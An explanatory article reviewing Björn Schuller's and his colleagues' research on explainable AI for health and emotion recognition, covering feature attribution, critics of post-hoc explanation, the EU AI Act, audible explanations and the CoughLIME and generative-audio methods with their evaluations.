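# Björn Schuller on explainable and trustworthy AI for health and emotion recognition

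## Why does Björn Schuller say that health and emotion AI must explain itself?

Björn Schuller is a computer scientist who works on systems that detect illness or recognise emotion from voices, coughs, heart sounds, faces and body signals. He took his degrees at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), including a doctorate on speech and emotion recognition, and returned in 2023 as Full Professor of Health Informatics. He has also worked since 2013 at Imperial College London, where he is Professor of Artificial Intelligence. Much of his reputation comes from affective computing, the study of systems that recognise, interpret or simulate human emotion. The author biography in *A novel policy for pre-trained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2021) lists him as president emeritus of the field's professional association and former editor in chief of its IEEE journal.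 TUM's profile page, *Prof. Dr. Björn Schuller*, names him as co-founding chief executive and current chief scientific officer of audEERING, a voice-analysis company. He therefore stands to gain if people accept software that analyses how they speak, which is relevant to his and his co-authors' claim that explanations build trust.

His papers on explanation, nearly all co-written and some led by junior colleagues, share the claim that a system that judges someone's health or feelings should also give its reasons in a form that patients, doctors and other users can follow. MCML, the Munich machine-learning centre that hosts his group, includes "transparent, and trustworthy methods" in the group's aim on its page *Research Group Björn Schuller*. The group's 2026 publications include a pilot study of speech in heart failure, a model for classifying coughs and a method for explaining heart-sound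 classifiers.

### What counts as an explanation

Most of these systems are black-box models, meaning that people cannot follow how they turn an input into an output, usually because they have millions of learned parameters. Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods that help people understand why an AI system gave a particular output.

One way to explain a model's output is feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to that output. A voice classifier for depression can serve as an example. *HEAR4Health* (Triantafyllopoulos, Kathan and colleagues, 2023), a plan for bringing computer audition, the automatic analysis of sound, into medicine, cites earlier studies which found that depressed speakers tend to have a lower and flatter pitch, pause more, and show more jitter and shimmer, small irregularities in the voice. Suppose that a model uses these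 features of a phone call to score how likely the caller is to be depressed, from 0 to 1. One caller gets 0.80, where the average caller gets 0.50. An explanation might credit +0.20 to the long pauses, +0.15 to the narrow pitch range and −0.05 to the jitter, which add up to the difference of 0.30.

Sun, Akman and Schuller (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Medical Applications*, a review of over a hundred studies, put this in general terms. A model f takes an input x, here the list of voice measurements, and returns an output y = f(x), here 0.80. An explanation is then

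z = Explain(f, x)

where the form of z depends on the method. It may be a set of scores, or it may be a handful of earlier recordings that resemble this one. One family of methods arrives at its scores by disturbing the input. Change x by a small amount δ (slightly shorter pauses, say), run the model again, and see how far the output moves: Δy = f(x + δ) − f(x).

Post-hoc methods explain a finished model without changing it. Ante-hoc methods, as the reviewers call them, build a model that people can understand from the start. One example would be a logistic regression on five voice measurements, because a doctor can look up the single weight given to each. According to Sun, Akman and Schuller, such models often lose some accuracy, whereas post-hoc methods can handle very complex models but only approximate how they work, and the resulting explanations can themselves be hard to understand.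 Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one caller's score but doesn't show how the model treats pauses in general, which a global explanation describes.

The formula has no term for whether the caller is in fact depressed, and none for the person who reads the explanation. So z can be entirely faithful, meaning that it matches what the model used, even when the model is wrong. And only a trial with nurses can show whether a nurse draws the right conclusion from z. Much of the dispute over explanation in medicine is about these two gaps.

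### From accuracy contests to the patient's entitlement

An early version of the argument had little to do with patients. Baird, Hantke and Schuller (2019), in *Responsible and Representative Multimodal Data Acquisition and Analysis*, were writing about how researchers gather recordings of people. Their main worry was selection bias: if a data set misrepresents some groups, whatever learns from it will copy the fault. They asked researchers to plan for five things before collecting anything, with initials that run from A to E:

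- Auditability: a human checks data that software has gathered or that paid strangers on the internet have labelled.
- Benchmarking: researchers record data in compatible ways, so that they can compare systems across databases.
- Confidence: the system reports how sure it is of each prediction, which matters most where a wrong answer could hurt someone in care.
- Data-reliance: the data are free of error for their intended purpose. Here the authors add a warning about misused p-values.
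- Explainability: people can interpret the model, and it has a clear use.

In a short passage on explainability, Baird and colleagues wrote that the pursuit of accuracy had dominated machine learning. Open contests, in which teams try to beat a baseline score, had sped up progress while explainability lagged. Without explainability, they wrote, results alone are "potentially meaningless". They named two contest series, one on speech and one on audio-visual emotion, and for both they cited papers with Schuller as first author, so he was criticising a culture he had helped to build. They suggested a modest remedy, using visualisation to see what a network has picked up.

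By 2023 the focus had shifted to patients, who Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues wrote "are entitled to an explanation" of a diagnosis or a treatment plan. They expected doctors to make the decisions with AI as a tool, and so to need to understand its outputs and workings. They added that developers who understand a model can improve it. They also wanted explanations to serve as a check for bias, alongside tests of every component on every group of patients. They particularly recommended counterfactuals, which show a doctor what the model would have decided had some feature been different. For example, a counterfactual could show whether the caller's score would drop below 0.50 with ordinary pauses, or change if the caller were a man. In the same passage they recommended explanations that people can hear, which Schuller and others had proposed in 2021.

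If patients have a right to know the reasons for their treatment, they have it whether or not the reasons do them any good, so that right doesn't depend on experimental evidence. Most of the claims in the medical review, however, are about consequences, and evidence can count for or against them.

### The patient's case and the doctor's case

Sun, Akman and Schuller first argue that AI must explain itself because every model makes mistakes. After a harmful error, it is often unclear who is responsible: the doctor, the hospital, the manufacturer, the programmer or the people who assembled the training data. An opaque model makes it harder to assign blame, which leaves the patient unprotected. They add that patients without medical knowledge struggle to see what a diagnosis is based on, so they cannot fully take part in decisions about their own care, and trust between doctor and patient suffers.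 They also cite privacy, though its link to explanation is weak, because a model that anyone can understand may still leak data.

Doctors have to evaluate the reasoning behind a diagnosis or treatment, but an opaque model hides it. They may then doubt the model's recommendations and stop using it. The reviewers add that doctors without technical training learn little from a tool whose workings they cannot see, which holds back their professional development.

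The point about blame is sound but limited. If an attribution showed that the depression score came from the hum of one clinic's recorder, investigators would know to look at whoever collected the data. That would be evidence about the cause of the error, but law and contract would still determine who must answer for it, and the reviewers do not describe how an explanation would settle that.

To support the claim about taking part, they cite the 2023 GP Patient Survey by NHS England and Ipsos, which had 760,000 respondents. An estimated 60% felt fully involved in medical decisions, and the rest felt involved only to some extent or not at all. In 2022, 10% did not feel involved. The survey measures how involved patients feel in their care generally. It does not compare patients whose doctors used an opaque model with patients whose doctors used none, so it cannot show that opaque AI keeps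 patients out of decisions or that explanations would help them take part. If anything, it suggests that about four in ten patients feel less than fully involved even with a human doctor, who can give reasons. To test the claim, researchers would have to vary the explanation and keep the rest of the consultation the same.

### What the medical review concedes

The same paper sorts 19 techniques and finds that most of those used in medicine are post-hoc and visual, typically producing a heat map over a scan. Different techniques can give contradictory explanations, and a human expert then has to step in, which adds to the workload and undermines trust. Most studies apply only one technique, so they can't detect these contradictions.

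Many applications remain experiments on public data sets of uneven quality, without direct collaboration with hospitals or testing in a real clinic. Few address fairness or bias. Work on audio lags well behind work on images. The reviewers' table of audio applications has five rows, including one for CoughLIME, a method that explains cough classifiers, while the table for images includes applications for body parts from the brain to the teeth.

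Evaluation is the weakest part of this research. Sun, Akman and Schuller complain that researchers report accuracy to a decimal place but describe their explanations in phrases such as "enhancing transparency", with no agreed benchmark. Their own summaries sometimes have the same problem. They write that one COVID-19 X-ray system's prediction quality improved significantly once LIME and Grad-CAM, two post-hoc methods, were added, "despite a reduction" in the F1 score. But F1 is a standard measure of prediction quality, and post-hoc methods by definition don't change a model's predictions. In a glaucoma study, 15 physicians assessed an explainable system and found it easy to use. Its developers believed that explanation had made the diagnosis more trustworthy, but when they compared their results with earlier systems, they found that adding explanation may have reduced accuracy.

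The reviewers want recognised institutions to set the definitions, and they want a scoring scheme that weighs explainability together with accuracy. They also recommend formal XAI, which derives explanations by logical proof so that others can verify them, although it still needs to become more computationally efficient. They ask for closer work with hospitals and extensive tests with the people who will use the explanations.

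### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a user's willingness to rely on a system, while trustworthiness is whether the system deserves it. Users can trust a system that doesn't deserve it or distrust one that does, but the medical review tends to treat the two as the same. In its glossary, Sun, Akman and Schuller write that trustworthiness demands that XAI "improves user trust" by guaranteeing a dependable decision process. Without that guarantee, an explanation may still improve trust, which creates a danger usually called over-reliance. For example, a screening nurse might read that the caller's long pauses produced the score of 0.80 and accept the score because long pauses sound like depression. If the model had actually responded to the recorder's hum, and the explanation was a poor approximation, the nurse would have been safer with no explanation, because the score alone might have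 prompted a second look.

The argument about doctors has the same weakness. The reviewers count it as a drawback when doctors doubt a model and use it less. That is true only if the model is good, because doubting a bad model protects the patient.

User studies do not always distinguish warranted trust from misplaced trust. Sun, Akman and Schuller describe an experiment in which Mertes and colleagues tested explanations for a classifier that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. They compared two established attribution methods with counterfactual images, which are altered versions of an X-ray that show what would have changed the classifier's verdict. Participants given the counterfactuals did better on measures of their mental model of the system, satisfaction, trust, emotion and belief in their own ability. The mental model measure bears on understanding. Any rise in the trust score counts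 as a success, though the score alone does not show whether the trust is warranted.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, question whether explainability builds trust among health workers and gives insight into how a model decides, the same benefits that Schuller's co-authors claim. They review current techniques and describe failures that could mislead someone making a decision about an individual patient. Until better methods exist, they prefer rigorous validation, both inside and outside the institution that built the model, as a more direct way to achieve the same goals. They caution against requiring models in clinical use to be explainable.

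Babic and colleagues reached a similar position in the same year in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). They point out that a substantial share of the AI-based medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed onto the market were black boxes. In practice, demanding explanations of such devices means demanding post-hoc ones, and they warn against doing so. The trade outlet Health Exec, in *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, quotes their reasoning that the black box remains the basis of the decision, and that the rationale provided afterwards gives people a false impression that they understand it better. Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding".

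This is a strong objection to post-hoc explanation at the bedside. It also applies to the argument that patients are entitled to reasons, since a patient with a right to reasons has a right to the real ones, which an unfaithful explanation does not give. But the objection is narrower than the titles suggest. It does not apply to models that are readable by design, and it has much less force against developers who use explanations to look for faults, since they can follow up a suspicious attribution with a further experiment, which a nurse on a shift cannot do. Validation is also limited, because it can show that a model is right for nine in ten patients at the hospitals that tested it without telling the tenth patient anything.

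Schuller's papers don't answer the critics point by point, but they do suggest a reply. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues put evaluation across all patient groups first, with explanations as a complement, and they require textual explanations to have "fidelity and correctness". On that reading, they and the critics could agree on a good deal. The remaining dispute is whether a hospital should reject a well-validated model because nobody can explain it. Sun, Akman and Schuller call it crucial to guarantee explainability in health care, while Ghassemi and colleagues would let the hospital use the model. The evidence the reviewers themselves gathered shows contradictory methods and few clinical tests, so the critics have the stronger argument on this point for now.

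Schuller is also last author of *Towards Friendly AI* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), a review with a wider ethical aim. It covers the arguments for and against Friendly AI, a proposal for developing AI more equitably and fairly, and gives a formal definition of it. Explanation alone would not make AI fair in this sense, because a lender could publish every weight in a model that treats applicants unfairly.

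### Emotion recognition and European law

Researchers can check for a tumour with a biopsy, but they have no comparable test for a feeling. In *Affective computing has changed*, Schuller, Mallol-Ragolta and colleagues (2026) recall that self-reports of inner emotion proved too subjective, so the field turned to perceived emotion, which usually means asking several people to label each recording. An explanation of the output "angry" therefore shows why the model predicts that annotators will hear anger, but it does not show whether the speaker is angry.

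Researchers outside Schuller's circle also see a need for explanation. In *Assessing Mental Health with AI*, an interview from the German research centre TRR 318, David Johnson attributes the growing interest in it to European regulation and to mental-health practitioners' need to know that recommendations are accurate for every group they treat. Johnson, who led a review of explainable affective computing, also finds that researchers have hardly evaluated the methods, so designers have no clear information on which types of explanation work best. Johnson would like more work on audio.

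The regulation is the European Union's AI Act, which defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, including voices, faces and brain signals. The Act has banned such systems in workplaces and education since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, it generally classes them as high-risk. Providers, meaning whoever puts these systems on the market, must document each system and its data, monitor its risks after release, and make it transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output. People exposed to such a system must be told that it is running. The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these duties until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind.

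The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system of this kind contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. They can demand a clear account of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, which is close to what Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues say patients are entitled to. The Act does not require a feature attribution, and a clinic could probably comply by sending a well-written letter.

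While the law moved towards explanation, AI models were becoming larger and harder to interpret. In the abstract of *Computer Audition Disrupted 2.0*, a talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Schuller describes a "plate displacement" in which foundation models, large models trained on broad data and then used for many tasks, are absorbing a field that once depended on highly specialised features and data sets. *Affective computing has changed* is the fullest test of that idea for emotion, but it does not discuss explanation. Its prompts asked language models to name the emotion in a face or a sentence and to leave out explanations, presumably because one-word answers are easier to score.

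Their results show why readable features are losing ground. One experiment used photographs of faces with seven possible labels, so guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. Some classifiers worked from action units, a standard code for facial muscle movements that a person can read and check. The best of these reached 29.7% accuracy, while a network that took in the raw image reached 43.9%. LLaVA, a general model not trained specifically for emotion recognition, reached 39.3% from the image alone, but only 20.5% when Schuller and colleagues added the list of action units to its prompt. These are small models from 2023, far behind those of 2026, and Schuller and colleagues note that action units are hard to measure in everyday photographs. Even so, a developer who cared only about accuracy would have dropped the action units, which a doctor could check.

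The same paper raises a problem for the critics' alternative, because the validation that Ghassemi and colleagues want needs data that the model cannot have been trained on. Foundation models learn from huge amounts of internet data, and Schuller and colleagues ask whether anyone can guarantee that the test examples were not included. They compare the state of evaluation to a "shell game" and think it likely that, on the six most popular emotions, the models merely repeat their training data. A hospital can record its own data, but this is slow and expensive for rare diseases, or for depressed speech in a less studied language.

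## How would an AI explain its decisions in sound?

*Towards Sonification in Multimodal and User-friendly Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schuller, Virtanen and colleagues, 2021) introduces the idea that an AI system could let people hear the reasons for its decisions. Sonification means conveying information through sound, usually sound other than speech. The paper gives the example of someone who asks a friend "why do you think I'm sad?" The friend may answer by imitating them: "because you were so Hmmmmm-mmm-mmm". The five-page position paper, written for a conference on multimodal interaction, contains no experiment or working system.

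### The reasons for sound

The case for explaining a model's decisions in sound is strongest when its input is also sound. Developers often explain an audio model by highlighting the regions that most influenced its output on a spectrogram, a picture that shows time from left to right, frequency from bottom to top and energy as brightness. Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, call spectrograms too technical for lay users and even for specialists who aren't engineers. *Beyond saliency* (2025) similarly states that speech has no intuitive visual form. Playing back the influential part of the recording avoids the need for a picture. Even so, *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) reports that many explanations of audio models still consist of pictures or numbers.

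Schuller and colleagues also want to use sound to explain models that work on other kinds of data. A surgeon during an operation, or someone in a self-driving car, could hear an explanation without looking away. Sound unfolds over time, so it may suit decisions that also unfold over time, such as tracking emotion through a conversation. They add that listeners can follow several rhythms and harmonies at once. They expect children, older people and people with impaired sight to be among those who benefit.

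Some of these reasons are better than others. People with impaired sight clearly need something other than a heat map, and *A Survey of Accessible Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research* (Nwokoye, Peixoto and colleagues, 2024) links accessible explanations to digital inclusion. But software that reads a written explanation aloud might meet that need too. The 2021 paper cites nothing for its claim that children and older people process sound more easily, and many older people have hearing loss. Surgeons already have to listen to alarms, monitors and colleagues.

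### Five answers to "why sad?"

The paper mentions several ways to explain a decision in sound but doesn't develop any of them in detail. An invented example shows how they differ. A woman leaves a voice message, "I'm fine, see you tomorrow", with a radio playing behind her. A model labels the message sad, with a score of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1.

**Similar examples.** The system could search its training data for recordings labelled "sad" and play the ones most like the message. One way is to choose the clips xᵢ with the smallest distance ‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖, where h(x) is the model's internal numerical summary of the message and h(xᵢ) is its summary of the clip. The woman might hear three strangers speaking quietly with long pauses. She would have to guess what the clips had in common with her message, which could be the sound of a cheap microphone.

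A training clip that sounds like the recording being assessed also may not have influenced the decision. Schuller and colleagues want to point back to the data that drove the decision, so developers would have to estimate how the score would change if those clips had been left out of training. In a hospital, it may also be inappropriate to play one patient's recording to another, because a voice can identify a person. The paper suggests using generative models to produce new, realistic examples, which might help protect patients' privacy.

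A prototype is a typical member of a category, and a "criticism" is an outlier. For "sad", a prototype might be slow, flat speech and a criticism might be loud sobbing. Such examples describe the category as a whole, so the woman would learn little from them about her own message. They would be more useful to a doctor deciding whether to adopt the model. If all the prototypes were recordings of actors, the doctor would have reason to doubt that the model works on patients.

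**Counterfactuals.** The system looks for a recording x′ that is as close as possible to the original x but gets another label:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = "neutral"

where d measures how much two recordings differ. The woman might hear herself say the same words with shorter pauses and a livelier melody. The difference between the two versions is the explanation.

Much depends on how developers define d. Schuller and colleagues describe counterfactuals as adversarial examples, a term that often refers to inputs with changes too small for people to notice. A recording changed that slightly would get a different label but sound identical to the original, so the woman would learn nothing from it. For the method to be useful, developers have to restrict it to changes that people can hear.

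**Source separation.** Software can split a recording into its component sounds, x = s₁ + s₂, in this case the voice and the radio. The system can then remove one source and run the model again. If the score fell from 0.80 to 0.35 without the radio, the system would play the radio to the woman, who would hear that her score had depended largely on a slow ballad. The paper cites existing methods for separating speakers and musical instruments, and calls for versions that isolate whatever mattered to a decision.

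This approach works best when the evidence is a distinct sound, such as a cough in a noisy room. It is less helpful for sadness, because pitch, pace and pauses are properties of a single voice, not separate sources.

An AI could also use sound to explain decisions based on other kinds of data. Suppose the system also reads the woman's heart rate from her watch. It could play a tone that grows louder whenever her heart rate pushed the model towards "sad". Schuller and colleagues suggest turning images, signals from medical sensors and even the model's internal weights into sound in a similar way. Unlike a replayed voice, such a tone means nothing until the user has learned what it represents. The paper also mentions explanations in synthetic speech, which users can understand without this learning but which are essentially texts read aloud.

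### A test of audible counterfactuals

Two months after the proposal appeared, Zhang and Lim released a study that comes close to the sad-voice example. They trained a classifier on 7,356 clips of 24 actors speaking fixed sentences in eight emotions, and built a generator to change a clip's emotion while keeping the words and the speaker. A classifier recognised the intended emotion in only 30.7% of the synthetic clips, where guessing would give 12.5%. This was too poor for the user studies, so they used real recordings of the same actor saying the same sentence in another emotion instead.

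They recruited 175 people online and excluded 14 who never played a clip. The participants named the emotion in new clips without seeing the model's answer. One group received no explanation. The others received a heat map over the spoken words, the comparison clips, those clips with a table of vocal cues, or all three. The table described differences in plain words, such as the voice being quieter and having more pauses than in the happy version.

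People who had both clips and cues gave a significantly higher probability to the correct emotion than people with no explanation (p = 0.0007). The clips alone produced a smaller gain that did not meet the study's strict significance threshold of 0.005 (p = 0.016). The heat map did not help, and neither did all three together, perhaps because that was too much to take in. Sound seems to have worked best when people also had words describing what to listen for. Zhang and Lim chose only clips that the model had classified correctly and explained coherently, so their study did not test whether audible explanations help people catch a model's mistakes.

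### The research plan

Schuller and colleagues divide the work into four milestones. Under "XAI core", researchers would develop methods that trace a decision through the whole system, from the training data to the model's internal state. "Sonification" covers the algorithms that turn the findings into sound people can understand intuitively. "Personalisation" means finding out what different users, such as children or older people, need. Under "evaluation", they would choose or develop measures to test the prototypes.

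The evaluation plan is the most useful part, because the paper's case depends on sound being better than the alternatives, at least for some people. The authors want to compare sonified explanations with the best visual and textual ones, and to test combinations. They would recruit gender-balanced groups that vary in age and comfort with technology, then record how long users take, how many errors they make and whether they succeed. They would also study users' beliefs about how the system works. A fair comparison would have to present the same content in each format. If listeners heard only the two decisive seconds while readers had to search a heat map of the whole message, the listeners might do better because someone had already picked out the relevant part for them.

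*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026) builds on the proposal but covers no sounds other than speech. It compares spoken and written explanations only in a simulation, without human listeners. From 360 artificial data points, Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that text conveys more for the effort it takes, while voice brings trust closer to the model's real reliability. This result comes partly from their assumptions that a perfect text loses no information and that any distortion in the voice version is a loss.

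The risks that Schuller and colleagues list are mostly obstacles to the research. There are no ready data or benchmarks, and no established design for such an experiment. Researchers would have to protect the data they collect, find effective combinations of sound, text and images, and show that results from small case studies apply to a wider range of users. Schuller and colleagues do not discuss over-reliance, although users may find a replayed sigh more persuasive than a number.

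### Claims that go beyond the evidence

The paper states, without a citation, that people perceive and understand "massive information" better by ear than by eye. People's ability to follow several instruments at once supports a much narrower claim, about patterns that unfold together in time. It does not show that someone could take in forty feature attributions more easily as tones than as a bar chart. The authors also expect, again without evidence, that listeners would notice biases in a data set more easily than viewers would. That is plausible for accents missing from a speech collection, but much less so for skin colours missing from a photo collection.

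They also call the use of sound for explanations "totally unexplored" in XAI, although in their conclusion they call it only "much under-explored". The milder wording is right, because a 2020 method called audioLIME had already used source separation to produce explanations that people could listen to, and Winters, Kalra and Walker had sonified a melanoma classifier in *Hearing Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

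In a system by Winters and colleagues, a doctor photographs a suspicious mole and hears a sound generated from the classifier's penultimate layer, the set of numbers the model computes just before classifying the image. The researchers tested three general designs on seven novice listeners. They measured sensitivity (the share of melanomas listeners identified), specificity (the share of harmless moles they cleared) and whether listeners improved with practice. The simplest design gave the highest average accuracy, but a trained dermatologist preferred a richer one that compressed the whole layer into a sound people could follow. When the researchers trained the AI on sounds from that design, its accuracy improved further.

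The ranking of the designs is tentative because there were only seven listeners. The test also measured whether people could recover a diagnosis from the sound, which they might do without understanding why the model had reached it, so one could argue that the system sonified an output rather than explained it. The melanoma study still fits the 2021 paper's definition of the field, which includes sonifying a model's internal numbers. The difference between the novices' results and the dermatologist's preference also supports that paper's call for personalisation.

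### Which explanations suit sound

*Sonification and augmented cognition* distinguishes sounds that alert people, sounds that let them monitor a changing state, such as blood pressure, and sounds that help them explore data. Explanations could serve all three purposes, though not equally well. A short warning that the model is relying on background noise is easy to understand. A continuous tone could show a surgeon that a model's reasons are shifting during an operation, as long as it doesn't mask an alarm. Exploring a full set of attributions by ear is much harder, because the listener has to remember earlier sounds while hearing later ones.

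Clinicians often need to compare explanations, which is harder with sound than with text. A doctor who wants to know whether pauses contributed more to a patient's depression score in March than in June can compare two numbers on a page at a glance, but would have to play two recordings in turn. If a colleague questions the decision a week later, the doctor can reread a written explanation, quote it in a letter or search for it in the patient's file. A sound file can also be stored, but nobody can skim it, and other patients on a shared ward may overhear it.

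Sound is more useful when the doctor needs to know what a term in the explanation means. "Increased jitter" means little to someone who has never heard it, and a two-second clip would make it clear. A replayable clip could appear beside the written score. This is closer to the combined explanations that the 2021 paper also recommends than to its larger claims about explaining decisions through sound.

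### What foundation models might add

Schuller returned to the idea three years later with two of his co-authors on the proposal, Virtanen and Mesaros. In *Computer Audition*, they and their colleagues (Triantafyllopoulos, Tsangko et al., 2024) expect foundation models to lead work on sonified explanations because these models can combine text and sound in one response. The models convert both into tokens, small units processed in sequence, and some can generate audio tokens that a decoder turns into sound. A model asked why the message sounded sad could reply that the pauses were long and then play a version with shorter ones. This would resemble the combination of clips and cues that helped Zhang and Lim's participants. Better generators could also remove the need for real recordings.

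In *Audio Explanation Synthesis with Generative Foundation Models*, Akman, Sun and Schuller (2024) use audio foundation models to generate explanations. Their later method (Akman, Sun and Schuller, 2025) uses audio language models to replace removed parts of a recording with alternatives that fit the context.

A fluent answer may not reflect how a model reached its decision, as Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller (2026) warn in *Acoustic Cue Alignment in Audio Language Models for Speech Emotion Recognition*. They tested how much the model Audio Flamingo 3 uses written descriptions of a voice, such as "very low" energy, when it also has the recording. On acted English speech with four emotions, its average recognition rate was 75.4% from audio alone, 77.6% with correct descriptions and 75.8% with reversed ones. The model evidently used the words somewhat but relied mainly on the sound.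 The experiment tested descriptions given to the model rather than reasons it wrote, so it doesn't show whether a model that mentions long pauses actually used them.

An audible counterfactual is easier to check than a written reason because developers can feed the recording back into the model. If the model still labels the version with shorter pauses "sad", the explanation was wrong. If the label changes, developers still have to check that the generator altered only the pauses and didn't also remove the radio.

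## How do the audible explanations built since then work, and do they help listeners?

In 2022 Schuller's group put part of the proposal into practice for software designed to detect COVID-19 from a recorded cough. *CoughLIME*, by Wullenweber, Akman and Schuller, describes a program that plays back the parts of a recording that most influenced the software's classification. Playing them back does not establish whether people can hear COVID-19 in a cough.

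The program extends LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a 2016 method for text and images. LIME removes parts of an input, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. It uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so it works with any classifier. SoundLIME, an earlier version for music, was not meant to produce explanations that people could listen to. Another, audioLIME, depends on separating a recording into its sound sources. A cough has only one source, so Wullenweber and colleagues had to find another way to divide it.

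### From a cough recording to a clip

Their best method cuts the recording at its quiet points. The program measures loudness over time, rounds it to the nearest 10 decibels so that small fluctuations don't create extra parts, and looks for local minima. It cuts at a minimum only if the loudness there is below the team's threshold of 75 decibels, so that a brief dip in the middle of a cough doesn't split it in two. A recording of three coughs would ideally give three parts.

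The program then makes many copies of the recording and silences random parts in each. It describes every copy z with a list z′ of ones and zeros, so (1, 0, 1) means that the second cough is silent. The classifier f scores each copy. A linear model g tries to predict those scores from the lists alone:

g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + w₃z′₃

The program looks for the weights w that make this loss as small as possible:

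L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The squared term is the linear model's error on one copy. The factor πₓ(z) makes errors count more on copies that closely resemble the original recording x, so the weights describe how the classifier treats recordings like this one rather than coughs in general.

Suppose the classifier gives a recording a COVID-19 score of 0.80. The score is 0.75 without the first cough, 0.40 without the second and 0.90 without the third. Weights of +0.05, +0.40 and −0.10, with w₀ = 0.45, reproduce all four scores, so the second cough is the main evidence for COVID-19 and the third counts against it.

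The program makes the audible explanation by ranking the parts by the size of their weights, ignoring the sign, and playing the top k together. With k = 1, the listener hears the second cough. With k = 2, the listener also hears the third, but can't tell from the sound that it lowered the score. Wullenweber and colleagues also provide a picture that colours the parts green or red depending on whether they raised or lowered the score. Someone who only listens would need one clip of the parts that raised the score and another of the parts that lowered it.

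The linear model can also miss combinations. If the classifier reacted only to two coughs in quick succession, silencing either one would remove the effect, but the linear model would have to give each cough a separate weight.

### Checking the explanations by silencing them

The team tested CoughLIME on CIdeR, a neural network Schuller had helped develop, which was trained on 1,040 samples from the DiCOVA research contest. They generated explanations for 218 of the recordings, silenced the parts with the largest weights, and counted how often CIdeR still predicted the same class. For comparison, they silenced the same number of randomly chosen parts. If the explanations are faithful, silencing the parts with the largest weights should change the prediction more often than silencing random ones.

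They summarised the difference in a new measure, ΔAUC, the area between the two curves divided by the width of the range tested:

ΔAUC = [∫ y₂(c) dc − ∫ y₁(c) dc] / (cₙ − c₁)

Here c is the percentage of parts silenced, running from c₁ to cₙ. The curve y₁ shows the percentage of predictions that stay the same when the most relevant parts are silenced first, and y₂ shows that percentage when the parts are chosen at random.

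An example with invented numbers shows how to calculate ΔAUC. Suppose the team silences 25%, 50% and 75% of the parts. Predictions stay the same in 70%, 50% and 40% of cases when it silences the most relevant parts first, and in 85%, 75% and 60% when it chooses parts at random. The gaps are 15, 25 and 20 percentage points. The trapezoid rule averages neighbouring gaps, which gives 20 points between 25% and 50% silenced, and 22.5 between 50% and 75%. These intervals are equally wide, so ΔAUC is the average of the two values, 21.25 points.

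Wullenweber and colleagues tried five ways of dividing the recordings:

| Way of splitting | What the parts are | ΔAUC |
|---|---|---|
| Loudness | Stretches between quiet points | 19.48% |
| Temporal | Slices of time | 13.26% |
| Spectral | Bands of frequency | 9.38% |
| Loudness-spectral | A combination of loudness and frequency | 5.68% |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | Sound patterns and the times when they are active | 4.13% |

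All five methods beat random selection. The most elaborate one came last, and the best one is also the easiest for a listener to follow, since its parts are meant to be whole coughs. The ranking is less certain than the precise scores make it look, because the methods produce parts that differ in number and size. For example, removing one long cough deletes more sound than removing one narrow band of frequencies.

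CoughLIME calculates its weights by silencing parts of a recording, and the test also silences parts, so a good result mostly confirms that the linear model predicts the effect of silence. A cough recording with a sudden gap may be unlike anything in CIdeR's training data, and the gap itself might change the network's output. The random comparison controls for this only partly, since the top-ranked parts may be longer or louder than the others.

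### Explanations from a generator

Akman, Sun and Schuller later developed two methods that generate sound. They presented the first in 2025 at ICASSP, a signal-processing conference. It uses EnCodec, a foundation model with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses a recording into an embedding, a grid of numbers that summarises the sound, and the decoder rebuilds the recording from the embedding. The researchers left the encoder unchanged and trained a classifier on the embeddings.

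They then scored each number in Z with an existing attribution method, integrated gradients. It starts from a neutral baseline b, moves in a straight line to the actual embedding, and adds up how strongly the classifier's output F responds to each number along the way:

attributionᵢ = (zᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂zᵢ at b + t(z − b)] dt

The system keeps the highest-scoring share of the numbers and replaces the rest with numbers from an encoded recording of noise. The decoder turns the result into sound. The system works in the embedding because a single frequency in a recording means little to a listener, while a learned summary may capture something closer to a word or a tone of voice.

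The team tested this on Speech Commands, a collection of spoken keywords, and on the Toronto Emotional Speech Set, in which speakers say the same words with different emotions. The classifiers were right 85.4% of the time on the first and 96.4% on the second. The table shows how often a classifier made the same prediction when given only the highest-scoring features, chosen either from the embedding or directly from the recording.

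| Share of features kept | Keywords, embedding | Keywords, recording | Emotion, embedding | Emotion, recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.1% | 18.6% | 21.9% | 57.7% |
| 20% | 87.6% | 25.4% | 55.7% | 59.8% |
| 40% | 91.6% | 27.3% | 62.5% | 62.3% |
| 60% | 93.9% | 28.4% | 73.6% | 63.2% |
| 80% | 97.1% | 31.2% | 90.4% | 62.6% |

Akman and colleagues write that their method outperforms integrated gradients applied to the recording itself. It clearly does for keywords, but for emotion it does worse when the explanation keeps 10% or 20% of the features and only slightly better at 40%. At 10%, even a random selection from the recording preserved 52.8% of the emotion predictions. For emotion, the method is therefore weakest at producing the brief explanations that most listeners presumably want.

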